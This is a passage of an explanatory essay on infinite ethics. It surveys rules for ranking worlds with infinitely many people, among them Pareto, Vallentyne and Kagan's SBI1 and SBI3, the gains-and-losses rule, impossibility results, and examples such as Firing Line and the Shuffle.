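# Comparing Worlds with Infinitely Many Bearers of Value: Expanding Regions and Expanded Addition

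## Why totals cannot rank worlds with infinitely many people

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how to compare outcomes when the universe holds infinitely many people, or infinitely many of anything else that matters. Many moral theories judge an outcome at least partly by the total amount of good in it. If that total is infinite, no finite act of kindness or cruelty changes it, so it no longer distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones. Philosophers and economists have therefore looked for rules that compare two infinite outcomes directly, without computing a total for either. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan developed one family of such rules in 1997. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, defended axioms that support and strengthen part of it, and Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, reformulated it in terms of positions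 in space and time. All three works try to preserve the idea that value adds up.

Wilkinson begins with a rescue. An agent can save one person from death or save five others, and either way infinitely many more people with good lives exist elsewhere in the universe. Write 1 for a person who lives on and 0 for a person who dies now, and call the two outcomes W₁ and W₅:

| Person | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | … |
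|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| W₅ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Each row adds up to infinity. Using richer number systems, such as the transfinite cardinals and ordinals of set theory, does not help, because both rows still add up to the same infinite number. Averages do not distinguish the worlds either. Over the first n people (for n of six or more), the average is (n − 5)/n in W₁ and (n − 1)/n in W₅, and both approach 1 as n grows. Yet W₅ is plainly better, because five people are better off in it, only one is worse off, and each gains or loses the same amount.

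Other worlds have no total. If infinitely many lives have value k and infinitely many have value −k, the good sums to infinity and the bad to minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined. A world can also lack a total when the values shrink toward zero. Lauwers and Vallentyne consider the values 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, −1/5 and so on. Added in that order, they converge to about 0.307. But if one adds two positive terms before the first negative one, three before the second, four before the third and so on, the sum of the same values grows without bound. People have no privileged order, so there is no reason to treat either result as the true total.

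A *world* is a complete possible outcome, including everything of value in it at every time and place. A *location* is anything to which we assign value when comparing worlds, such as a person, a time or a point in spacetime; Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, traces the term to the philosopher John Broome. The kind of location used matters a great deal in infinite worlds, but for now the locations can be people. The *local value* at a location is the finite amount of value there. A theory is *finitely additive* if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of their local values. Utilitarianism, with people as locations and welfare as the value, is the standard example. The definition deliberately leaves out infinite worlds, since the dispute is about how a finitely additive theory should extend to them.

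The problem extends beyond utilitarianism. Wilkinson calls a view "minimally aggregative" if it says there is some reason to promote value impartially, and that this reason decides the matter when nothing else does. Somebody who believes in rights, promises and special duties to family can hold such a view. In the rescue no rights or promises are at stake, and the natural explanation of why one should save the five is that doing so produces more good. In an infinite world, however, it does not produce a larger total. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, named this threat "infinitarian paralysis" and argued that it extends to average utilitarianism and to views that give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom also explained why a familiar reply to Pascal's wager does not work here. A gambler can decline the wager by denying that heaven is worth infinitely much to them, but someone who holds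 that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts must accept that enough good parts make that value infinite.

Cosmologists take the infinite case seriously. Satellite measurements suggest that space has no overall curvature, which in the standard model fits an infinite universe. Inflation is the theory that space expanded very rapidly just after the Big Bang, and most versions of it lead to endlessly many "pocket universes", infinitely many of them hospitable to life. Hong and Russell (2024) observe in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that if space is infinite, then on natural assumptions there are almost surely infinitely many people.

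The puzzle is older than this cosmology. Frank Ramsey encountered it in the 1920s while working out how much a society should save if its future has no end. In 1965, Atsumi and von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing endless economic futures by their running totals, the idea behind economists' overtaking and catching-up criteria. Krister Segerberg discovered the problem independently in philosophy in 1976. His example was a firm that lasts forever, whose total profit is infinite whether it makes 1 a year or 1,000,000 a year. Mark Nelson rediscovered the problem in 1991, and Vallentyne offered a solution in 1993.

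### Pareto, and how much rearranging to ignore

Two principles guide the search for a replacement. *Pareto* applies to worlds with the same locations. If every location has at least as much value in W as in W′, then W is at least as good as W′, and if some location has more, W is better. *Finite Anonymity* is a principle of impartiality. If two worlds differ only in that two locations have swapped values, the worlds are equally good. Suppose also that the ranking is transitive, so that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Then rearranging finitely many values leaves a world equally good, because any such rearrangement can be made through a series of swaps.

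These assumptions already imply that W₅ is better than W₁ in the rescue case. Swapping the values of a and b in W₁ gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, …), which is exactly as good as W₁ by Finite Anonymity. W₅ differs from this rearranged world only at c, d, e and f, where W₅ has 1 and the rearranged world has 0. By Pareto, W₅ is better than the rearranged world, and so better than W₁. Economists call this way of comparing worlds the Suppes–Sen grading principle, and Lauwers (2014) notes in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* that every ranking that satisfies both Pareto and Finite Anonymity must agree with it.

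Pareto and indifference to finite reshuffling constrain an additive ranking of infinite worlds but do not supply one. In (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, …), one person is better off by 2 and another is worse off by 1 than in (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …), and no finite reshuffling lines the values up so that Pareto applies. A utilitarian who would accept that trade between two people in a finite world presumably wants to accept it here too.

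Finite Anonymity rules out the easiest repair, which is to discount value by its distance in time or space. A steep enough discount makes the total finite, so ordinary addition works again. But moving a benefit from a near person to a far one then makes the world worse, even though the benefit is the same size. According to figures in Lauwers's survey, at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, a benefit 200 years away must be about 16 times as big as a present one to justify the same sacrifice. At 2.7 percent, it must be about 206 times as big. Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible", though he used a discount rate in some of his own calculations. Wilkinson rejects discounting for the same reason, that it is not impartial.

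If impartiality forbids caring who or where the beneficiaries are, why stop at finitely many exchanges? Because full indifference to rearrangement contradicts Pareto. Take

A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
B = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …)

with the same people in the same order. B is a rearrangement of A. To produce it, move A's first 1 to place 1, its second to place 5, its third to place 9 and in general its kth to place 4k − 3, then fill the gaps in order with A's zeros. There are infinitely many zeros, so they never run out, and every value of A turns up exactly once in B. Anyone indifferent to all rearrangements must call the two worlds equally good. Now go through them place by place. B is nowhere better than A, and at places 3, 7, 11 and so on it is worse. By Pareto, A is better.

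*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) points out that a reshuffling can carry an infinite set into a proper part of itself, which is impossible for a finite set. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) compares (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). These differ only at the second place, yet each is a rearrangement of the other. Treating all rearrangements as equally good would therefore make it worthless to save one person without making anyone else worse off, which is the paralysis the new rules were supposed to prevent.

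Wilkinson denies that giving up full indifference means giving up impartiality. Impartiality requires indifference between two groups of beneficiaries when the groups are equally large and the benefits are the same. To apply it to A and B, we must first decide what "equally large" means. By cardinality, which counts two sets as equal if their members pair off one to one, the people with value 1 in A are as numerous as those in B. By containment they are more numerous, because A's beneficiaries include all of B's and more. By density they are also more numerous, because they occupy half the line and B's occupy a quarter. The argument seems right, since anyone who accepts Pareto has to drop cardinality as the measure of how many people benefit. But containment can compare two sets only when one includes the other, and density requires an order or a distance among the locations, which people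 do not have in themselves.

A weaker condition, *Permutation Invariance*, still holds. It requires only that rearranging two worlds in the same way doesn't change their ranking. Pareto comparisons satisfy it because relabelling people identically in both worlds doesn't change whether anyone is worse off.

### Why every usable rule leaves gaps

In 1980 the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking can be transitive, respect Pareto and Finite Anonymity, and also be *complete*, meaning that for any two worlds at least one is at least as good as the other. His proof starts from the incomplete ranking that settled the rescue and applies a general theorem by which any ranking of that kind extends to a complete one. The theorem relies on the Axiom of Choice, the axiom of set theory that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even an infinite collection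 with no rule for picking. So the proof shows that a complete ranking exists but does not describe one.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that this was not peculiar to Svensson's method. For infinite sequences of local values between 0 and 1, Zame proved that any ranking with all four properties is non-measurable, meaning that it is too irregular for the usual mathematical notion of size or probability to apply to it. The standard axioms of set theory do not yield such a ranking if one replaces the Axiom of Choice with the weaker choice axiom that suffices for nearly all of classical analysis. Even with the full axiom, nobody can prove that a particular formula defines a ranking with all four properties. In a correction to the paper, Greinecker and Nielsen have since given a counterexample to Zame's preliminary theorem that almost all pairs of sequences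 would not be strictly ranked. The results about constructing a ranking are unaffected.

Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached the same conclusion by another route, for worlds where the only local values are 0 and 1. The argument, also given in Lauwers's 2009 working paper of the same title, is roughly as follows. Any infinite set S of places in the sequence cuts the sequence into blocks. One world has value 1 in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 elsewhere, and another has value 1 in the even-numbered blocks and 0 elsewhere. A complete ranking must settle whether the even-block world is better. If it is, deleting the first cut reverses the answer, because the old even blocks become the odd ones and the old odd blocks, minus the first, become the even ones. Lauwers uses Pareto, Finite Anonymity and transitivity to show that every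 infinite S has an infinite subset that gets the opposite answer. A ranking with this property contains a non-Ramsey set, and set theory without the Axiom of Choice cannot prove that such sets exist. Lauwers concludes that even though the Axiom of Choice implies that such a ranking exists, no one will ever find one.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives some sense of what completeness would involve. It assigns infinite sums precise values in the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers with many different infinities. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. The result is infinitely large and positive if the odd stopping points count, and infinitely large and negative if the even ones do. An *ultrafilter*, a device that no finite description can fully specify, has to settle infinitely many such questions. Ord prefers to treat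 whatever varies with the ultrafilter as indeterminate, which is sensible but leaves the ranking incomplete again.

At least one condition must be given up, and the additive rules do not satisfy completeness. A rule is *silent* on a pair of worlds if it gives no verdict on them. Two worlds are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. A rule may be silent only because it needs strengthening. The theorems of Zame and Lauwers imply that any explicit rule that satisfies the other three conditions is silent on some pair of worlds, but they do not identify any particular pair as incomparable.

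Standards differ on how many pairs of worlds a rule may leave unranked. Bostrom describes a range, from rejecting a theory over a single bizarre hypothetical to asking only that it work well in the situations people are most likely to meet. Wilkinson's standard, "minimal completeness", falls between these. It requires a rule to compare the worlds that the available actions would bring about in every decision any agent will ever actually face. The rule may leave contrived pairs of worlds unranked if no one will ever choose between them. Nobody could prove that a rule meets this standard, since the proof would have to cover every decision anyone will ever make, but one realistic choice in which the rule cannot compare the options is enough to show that it fails.

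## Comparing worlds when locations have no order

Vallentyne and Kagan's first principle, SBI1 ("Strengthened Basic Idea One"), compares worlds that have the same locations. It doesn't use the positions of those locations, so it suits people, who have no natural order. A world U is "k-better" than a world V on a set of locations if U's total there is at least k units higher. In Lauwers and Vallentyne's version of SBI1, U is better than V if, for some fixed positive number k, any finite set of locations can be expanded to a finite set on which U is k-better and remains so after any further finite additions.

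SBI1 ranks (3, 0, 1, 1, 1, …) above (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …), a comparison that Pareto and finite reshuffling left open. Any finite group of people can be expanded to include the first two. The group's total is then higher by 1 in the first world, and adding more people doesn't change that difference, because everyone else has the same value in both worlds. In the rescue case, the difference settles at 4.

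SBI1 requires a fixed margin rather than just a lead because a world can lead in every large enough finite group without having a greater total. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) both add up to 1, so an additive theory should treat them as equally good. But the first world leads in every finite group that includes the first person, since no finite selection from the second world reaches 1. Over the first n people the lead is 1/2ⁿ, which falls below any positive k as n grows, so SBI1 does not rank the first world higher. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* credits the example to Vallentyne and Kagan.

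### The infinite soccer team

In 2000 the logician Joel David Hamkins and the philosopher Barbara Montero attacked a much weaker claim, that a world with more value at every location is better. They imagined a soccer team with infinitely many players, all on the field at once. A trainer raises everyone's talent by one unit:

| Position | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
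| Team A | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Team A′ | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Every level of talent on the field after the training was already there before it, so Hamkins and Montero concluded that the team is no better. According to their principle, *Isomorphism*, two worlds with the same pattern of value are equally good. Two worlds have the same pattern if their locations can be paired one to one so that both locations in each pair have the same value. If the locations have a natural structure, the pairing must preserve it, as the shift by one place does here.

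When locations have no structure, Isomorphism requires indifference to every rearrangement, which contradicts Pareto. Hamkins and Montero give up Pareto, so an argument against them needs other premises that they accept.

The example is also ambiguous about whether players or positions carry the value. Suppose each player improves by one unit and then moves to the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every player has improved, but the talent at every position is unchanged. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree that this team is no better, because they think a team's quality depends on its positions. They draw here on Tim Mulgan's *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002). The disagreement is over the version in the table, where the talent at each position goes up. Lauwers and Vallentyne add that in ethics, people are the most natural choice of location.

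### From one better player to Pareto

Lauwers and Vallentyne reply with four premises.

- *Transitivity*: the relation "at least as good as" is transitive, as in the argument about the rescue.
- *Sum*: worlds with finite totals rank by those totals. So (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) is better than (0.9, 0, 0, …). Where locations have no order, a world has a finite total only if adding its values in any order gives the same finite number.
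- *Loose Pareto*: the first half of Pareto, by which a world that is nowhere worse than another is at least as good. It never implies that a world is better.
- *Zero Independence*: for worlds with the same locations, U is at least as good as V if and only if U + W is at least as good as V + W, where one adds worlds location by location.

If we let W be −V in the last premise, comparing U with V becomes the same as comparing U − V with the zero world, which has value 0 at every location. Only the differences between U and V matter. The argument applies the premises to five teams:

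| Position | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| B′ | … | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| B″ | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| B* | … | 1 | 2 | 1 | … |
| B** | … | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |

B′ has a total of 1 and B has a total of 0, so B′ is better than B by Sum. B″ is at least as good as B′ by Loose Pareto, so B″ is better than B by Transitivity. A defender of Isomorphism can accept this, since B″ is not a rearrangement of B.

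B* and B″ both have infinite totals, so Sum doesn't rank them. But B* − B″ is B′, and B″ − B″ is B. Since B′ is better than B, Zero Independence implies that B* is better than B″. Loose Pareto then implies that B** is at least as good as B*, and so better than B″. The same reasoning applies to the soccer team in the original example. A′ − A has the value 1 everywhere, so it is B″, which is better than the zero world. So A′ is better than A, and Isomorphism is false.

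The general result is Pareto, which Lauwers and Vallentyne call Strong Pareto. Suppose U is nowhere worse than V and is better by d at one location. Sum implies that a world with d at that location and 0 elsewhere is better than the zero world. Loose Pareto implies that U − V is at least as good as that world. So U − V is better than the zero world, and U is better than V.

Hamkins and Montero accept Transitivity, Sum and Loose Pareto, so they must reject Zero Independence. One argument for Zero Independence is that, in finite worlds with the same locations, U's total is at least as large as V's exactly when the differences at each location (U's value minus V's) add up to zero or more. Another is that moving a location's zero point doesn't change the difference there. If a location has 10 units in U and 5 in V, raising its zero by three turns these into 7 and 2, and the difference is still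 5. Zero Independence amounts to the claim that such shifts never affect the ranking, even if they vary between locations, provided that each location's shift is the same in both worlds. This is hard to deny if value has no natural zero. Even if it has one, an additive theory's ranking of finite worlds with the same locations doesn't depend on it.

Egalitarians would reject Zero Independence, as Askell points out for a closely related principle. If two people at 0 and 100 move to 1 and 99, the differences are +1 and −1. The differences are the same if two people at 50 and 51 move to 51 and 50, but only the first change reduces inequality. Lauwers and Vallentyne can set this objection aside because they address only people who already think that value is additive.

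Among additive theorists the argument is strong but not conclusive, and its proponents concede that one can consistently deny the premise. Isomorphism also holds in finite worlds on any additive theory, so we cannot choose between the two principles by whether they hold there. In *New inconsistencies in infinite utilitarianism* (2002), Hamkins, Montero and Donniell Fishkind argued that several collections of principles that utilitarians rightly accept in finite worlds become inconsistent in infinite ones. Lauwers and Vallentyne also find it implausible to call two worlds equally good if their locations can be paired so that one world is better in every pair. This objection proves too much, because if we pair each position k of A′, where the talent is k + 1, with position k + 2 of A, where the talent is k + 2, then A is better in every pair. Team A′ has the advantage only if we compare each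 position with itself, as Pareto does.

The strongest objection to Isomorphism is what we must accept to keep it. Sum and Loose Pareto imply that one extra unit at every position improves a team of complete beginners, while Isomorphism implies that the same addition makes team A no better. Someone who thinks value is a matter of adding up benefits has more reason to drop Isomorphism than to accept both verdicts.

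### Adding gains and losses separately

The four premises generate a rule that is much easier to use than SBI1. Let G be the sum of the positive values of U minus V across all locations, and let L be the sum of the negative values. Either sum is 0 if it has no terms.

| G | L | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | U is better if G + L > 0, equally good if G + L = 0, worse if G + L < 0 |
| infinite | finite | U is better |
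| finite | infinite | V is better |
| infinite | infinite | none |

Lauwers and Vallentyne divide the rule into two principles. The first, *Differential Betterness*, is that U is better than V if the gains exceed the size of the losses by a finite or infinite amount. The second, *Differential Indifference*, is that the worlds are equally good if gains and losses are finite and cancel exactly.

To see why infinite gains outweigh finite losses, suppose one person loses 3 units and infinitely many others gain 1 each. By Sum, a world containing only a single 3 is as good as a world containing six halves. So we can replace the loss of 3 with losses of 1/2 for six of the gainers without changing the ranking. Those six are still ahead by 1/2 each, the other gainers are ahead by 1, and the original loser breaks even. By Pareto, the change is therefore an improvement. The proof handles any finite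 loss in the same way, by spreading it thinly over the gainers.

Differential Indifference applies when positive and negative values cancel exactly. In (−1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), G is 1 and L is −1, so this world is exactly as good as the zero world. SBI1 doesn't settle this comparison, because it only gives a condition for one world being better, and neither world stays ahead by a fixed amount. Adding 1 at every location in both worlds gives (0, 3/2, 5/4, 9/8, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …), which are equally good by Zero Independence, although both totals are infinite.

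Differential Betterness is equivalent to SBI1. Suppose the losses are finite and the gains exceed them by more than some amount e. Then some finite set of locations contains gains that exceed all the losses in the world by e/2. Adding further locations cannot bring U's lead below e/2, so e/2 serves as the fixed margin k. If the losses are infinite, adding enough locations with losses can eliminate any lead. Lauwers and Vallentyne recommend that future discussion use the simpler Differential Betterness instead of SBI1's wording.

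The rule also matches a version of the economists' *catching-up* criterion. By that criterion U is at least as good as V if the lower limit of the running total of U − V, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning in the long run, is zero or more. Times come in an order, but people do not, and the result can depend on how one lists them. Compare the zero world with

(1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, …).

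The running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and so on, and they climb without limit. But there are infinitely many people at 1 and infinitely many at −1, so one can list the very same people with the very same values as

(−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, …).

Now the running totals fall without limit, so the zero world ranks as better. The remedy is to require U to catch up with V under every possible listing. Lauwers and Vallentyne call this Weak Catching-Up and prove that it gives the same verdicts as the gains-and-losses rule.

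They call two worlds a *double infinity pair* if the gains and the losses between them are both infinite. For any such pair, one listing puts enough gainers before each loser to keep U ahead, and another keeps V ahead. The four premises do not imply that either world is better, because one can use an ultrafilter to construct complete rankings that satisfy all four. For any double infinity pair, some of these rankings place U above V and others place V above U.

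### Silence and incomparability

The rule's failure to rank some worlds is a serious weakness. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1,000 units each and infinitely many others lose 1 unit each. The rule does not rank the outcomes before and after this change, though the change can seem like an improvement. There is some reason not to rank them, because the result depends on how people are grouped. If each group contains one gainer and one loser, every group gains 999. If each group contains one gainer and 2,000 losers, every group loses 1,000. Both groupings include everyone exactly once, and nothing about the people themselves favours either.

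Lauwers and Vallentyne also believe that if locations have no natural structure, the worlds in a double infinity pair are incomparable, so no stronger rule could correctly rank them. They show that this follows from one more principle, *Restricted Transfers*, which they find plausible but do not defend. A restricted transfer moves value from a location above zero to one below zero, without taking either past zero. For example, going from (−1, 3) to (0, 2) is a restricted transfer, but going to (1, 1) is not, because the first location passes zero. The principle is that if U is better than V, any world obtained from U by restricted transfers, even infinitely many of them, is also better than V.

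To see how this would establish incomparability, suppose U is better than V in a double infinity pair. Then U − V is better than the zero world. At some location, U − V has a negative value, −n. Since the gains and losses elsewhere are both infinite, restricted transfers can bring every other location to 0. The resulting world should still be better than the zero world, but its total is −n.

The principle is inconsistent with the rule it was meant to support. Jeremy Goodman and Harvey Lederman give the counterexample in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. In sequence form, it compares (2, −2, 2, −2, …) with (1, −2, 1, −2, …). The first world is better by Pareto. If everyone at 2 gives 2 units to a neighbour at −2, the first world becomes the zero world, so by Restricted Transfers the zero world is better than (1, −2, 1, −2, …). But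 these last two worlds are a double infinity pair, which the argument was supposed to prove incomparable. Askell had already noticed trouble when one donor gives to several recipients and had limited each donor to one recipient, but each donor in the counterexample has only one. The original proof works if the principle covers only comparisons with the zero world. Goodman and Lederman see no independent reason to accept this repaired version, which in their view merely restates the idea that gains must outweigh losses.

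A better argument for incomparability uses Permutation Invariance, the requirement that rearranging two worlds in the same way leave their ranking unchanged. Askell gave a version of it. Let U be (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and V be (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Swapping neighbours turns each world into the other, so if either were better, the other would be better too, which is impossible. Suppose they are equally good. Removing every second 1 from U gives U⁻ = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …). U is better than U⁻ by Pareto, so V is also better than U⁻. But swapping the places where V has a 1 with the places where U⁻ has one exchanges V with U⁻, so U⁻ must also be better than V, which is again impossible. U and V are therefore incomparable.

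Goodman and Lederman generalise this to all worlds that contain only finitely many different levels of value. Their extra premise, *Quasi-Independence*, is that if U is at least as good as V, then mixing each with a third world in the same proportion, location by location, preserves that ranking. No transitive ranking that satisfies Quasi-Independence, Pareto and Permutation Invariance can compare two worlds that the gains-and-losses rule does not compare. Without Quasi-Independence, one could consistently rank (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), on the ground that any finite group of gainers gains more than an equally large group of losers loses.

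The restriction to finitely many levels also matters. Suppose U has 1 at infinitely many locations and 0 elsewhere, while V has 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on at infinitely many other locations and 0 elsewhere. V's values add up to infinity, so this is a double infinity pair. Goodman and Lederman describe a rule that satisfies all three conditions and ranks U higher. It applies to pairs like this one, where infinitely many gains exceed some fixed size but only finitely many losses exceed any fixed size, however small. So these arguments don't show that all double infinity pairs are incomparable. Many are if Permutation Invariance and Quasi-Independence hold, but a stronger rule may be able to rank others.

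### If an agent can affect only a finite region

Wilkinson's standard of minimal completeness requires only that a rule compare the options agents will actually face. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, consider how far a rule of this kind, which they call Sum of Differences, can meet this standard. They observe that almost every additive proposal for infinite worlds implies the rule. If an act changes the value at only finitely many locations, all other differences are zero, and we can compare the options as if the affected locations were the only ones. Physics gives some support for thinking that our acts are limited in this way. No signal travels faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for *heat death*, a state in which life as we know it is impossible. Our actions can reach only a finite region before then.

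However, on some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations will keep producing minds forever after heat death, and our present actions may affect which minds appear. Any two acts might then lead to a double infinity pair. Tarsney and Wilkinson respond by comparing the probabilities of the outcomes. For each location and each possible value there, they multiply the value by how much the choice changes its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a fair coin settles what happens at infinitely many distant locations, and an act changes only whether heads or tails is the good result. Each location has the same chances either way, so these locations add nothing to the sum. In one of their examples, only three locations have different chances under the two options. The expected total at those three is 3 under one option and 2 under the other, so the first is better. This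 method can give an agent a reason to choose one option even if the two worlds that would actually result are incomparable.

The reply does not cover every choice. Our descendants might create new universes or run infinitely many simulated minds, so an act that makes human survival more likely would also make those lives more likely. An agent who treats their own choice as evidence of what their near-duplicates elsewhere will do may also have to count effects at infinitely many locations. The extended rule can still rank some such acts. For example, it counts raising the probability of infinitely many lives at value 1 from 0.5 to 0.51 as an improvement. But if half of those lives have value 1 and half have value −1, in the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …), the same increase produces infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, and the rule gives no verdict. It also gives no verdict if an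 act makes a future society with welfare levels (2, 6, 2, 6, …) more likely and one with (3, 4, 3, 4, …) less likely. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that the choice of what to have for breakfast probably avoids this problem, but that choices affecting humanity's long-term survival may not. They note that principles that take account of how locations are spread out in space and time can give verdicts in some of these harder cases.

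## Expanding regions, and whether people or places carry value

Vallentyne and Kagan also proposed a stronger principle, SBI3 ("Strengthened Basic Idea Three"), for locations with a natural order or distance structure, as times and places have. In SBI3, that structure determines which groups of locations to add up.

A *bounded region* contains only finitely many locations with non-zero value. A *uniform expansion* enlarges it by a band of the same width on every side. In Wilkinson's statement of SBI3, a world U is better than a world V with the same locations if every bounded region has some uniform expansion on which U has the higher total, and U keeps the higher total on all further uniform expansions. This version omits SBI1's fixed margin, but the margin makes no difference to the cases below. The *cumulative difference* between two worlds within a region is the sum of one world's local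 values there minus the sum of the other's. Rules that rank worlds by cumulative differences over ever larger regions are called *expansionism*.

Wilkinson's main example is Firing Line. Infinitely many people stand in a line, and an agent must let either every second person die or every fifth. Call these worlds S and F, and write 1 for a person who survives and 0 for one who dies:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | … |
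|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Running lead of F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | … |

In every ten people, four survive only in F and one survives only in S. F and S are therefore a double infinity pair, and SBI1 does not rank them. SBI3 ranks F higher, because eight of any ten neighbours survive in F and five in S. F's lead therefore grows by 3 with every ten places, wherever the expansion starts. The people left over after counting in tens can reduce the lead by at most 1, so F is ahead by at least 2 in every unbroken stretch of ten or more.

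If the locations are places, SBI3 can also compare worlds that have no people in common. Askell imagines an endless archipelago with four people on each island. In one version three of the four are happy, and in the other, which has different inhabitants, only one is. Pareto over persons does not apply, because nobody exists in both worlds. But the islands exist in both, and the happier archipelago has the higher total from the first island onwards.

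### Better at every time, worse for every person

Vallentyne and Kagan left open what the locations of value are. In a finite world the choice doesn't matter, because adding up welfare person by person gives the same total as adding it up day by day, but in an infinite world the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about which world is better.

Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, challenged Vallentyne's 1993 rule with an example. Under that rule, one act produces more value than another if its running total stays higher from some time onwards. In Cain's case, infinitely many immortal people live at fixed positions in an infinite universe, with finitely many in any finite volume. A sphere one foot across appears among them, and its diameter grows by one foot a year. Under one option, everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy, each at a fixed rate. Under the other,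 everyone inside is happy and everyone outside suffers.

At any moment, the sphere of suffering contains finitely many people, while infinitely many are happy outside it, so the world with this sphere is better at every time than the world with the sphere of happiness. Yet it is worse for every person. Someone 100 feet from the centre is happy for 199 years, until the sphere reaches them, and then suffers forever. Everyone else eventually suffers forever too, and anyone inside the sphere at the start is never happy at all. Vallentyne's rule ranks the world with the sphere of suffering higher, and Cain thinks that no reasonable extension of utilitarianism could do so.

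The same problem arises without immortality or infinitely many people alive at once. In Cain's other case, the world starts with one person, the population triples every month, and everyone lives for eighty years and one month. On the first option, people are free of headaches in their first month and have one for the remaining eighty years. On the second, the reverse is true. If a month without a headache is worth +1 and a month with one is worth −1, each life is worth −959 on the first option and +959 on the second. But newcomers always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one, so the first option gives monthly totals of 1, 1, 3, 9 and so on, and a rule that adds up value by time ranks it higher.

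SBI3 over positions in space and time can differ from the time-based rule because, as Askell shows, its verdict on the spheres depends on how fast the regions grow in space compared with time. Suppose people are spread evenly. If the region's radius grows by ten feet for every extra year, nearly all the life in a large region is outside the sphere, and the world with the sphere of suffering ranks higher. If the radius grows by only a tenth of a foot, the sphere fills the region early on, about 85 percent of the life in the region falls inside the sphere, and the world with the sphere of happiness ranks higher. A rule that requires all such expansions to agree therefore gives no verdict. That is better than preferring the sphere of suffering, but it still gives the agent no reason to spare everyone an eternity of pain.

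### The Shuffle

Wilkinson's own example of the conflict, the Shuffle, involves no difference in anyone's welfare. Infinitely many people come to a line-dancing event, and the host chooses between two dances. Odd-numbered dancers have welfare 1 and even-numbered dancers have welfare 0 in both, but they stand in different places:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
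| First dance: dancer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | p₆ | p₇ | p₈ | p₉ | … |
| First dance: welfare | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Second dance: dancer | p₁ | p₂ | p₄ | p₆ | p₃ | p₈ | p₁₀ | p₁₂ | p₅ | … |
| Second dance: welfare | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … |

Pareto over persons implies that the dances are equally good. Pareto over positions implies that the first is better, because some places have more welfare in the first dance than in the second and none has less. SBI3 over positions also ranks the first dance higher, because its lead grows by 1 with every four places.

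That lead eventually exceeds any finite sum, which makes the verdict harder to accept. If a thousand dancers in the first dance were also in agony, each losing 1,000 units, the total loss would be a million units. The first dance would still be ahead again once the region had passed about four million places, and it would stay ahead. SBI3 would therefore rank it above the second dance only because its happy dancers stand closer together, even though a thousand people are far worse off in it and nobody is better off.

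Askell objects to expansionism on the grounds that "Ethics is concerned with people", not particularly with how welfare is spread over space and time. A place doesn't benefit from having a happy person in it. Wilkinson sees the appeal of this objection and would not personally mind being in the second dance, but argues that putting people first has unacceptable consequences for a theory.

### What Pareto over persons costs

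The price is that S and F in Firing Line become incomparable. Besides transitivity, the argument has three premises:

- Pareto over persons is true.
- Permutation Invariance holds over persons: if people trade places in the same way in two worlds, and the welfare at each place stays as it was, the ranking does not change.
- People could have stood elsewhere in the line and still been the same people.

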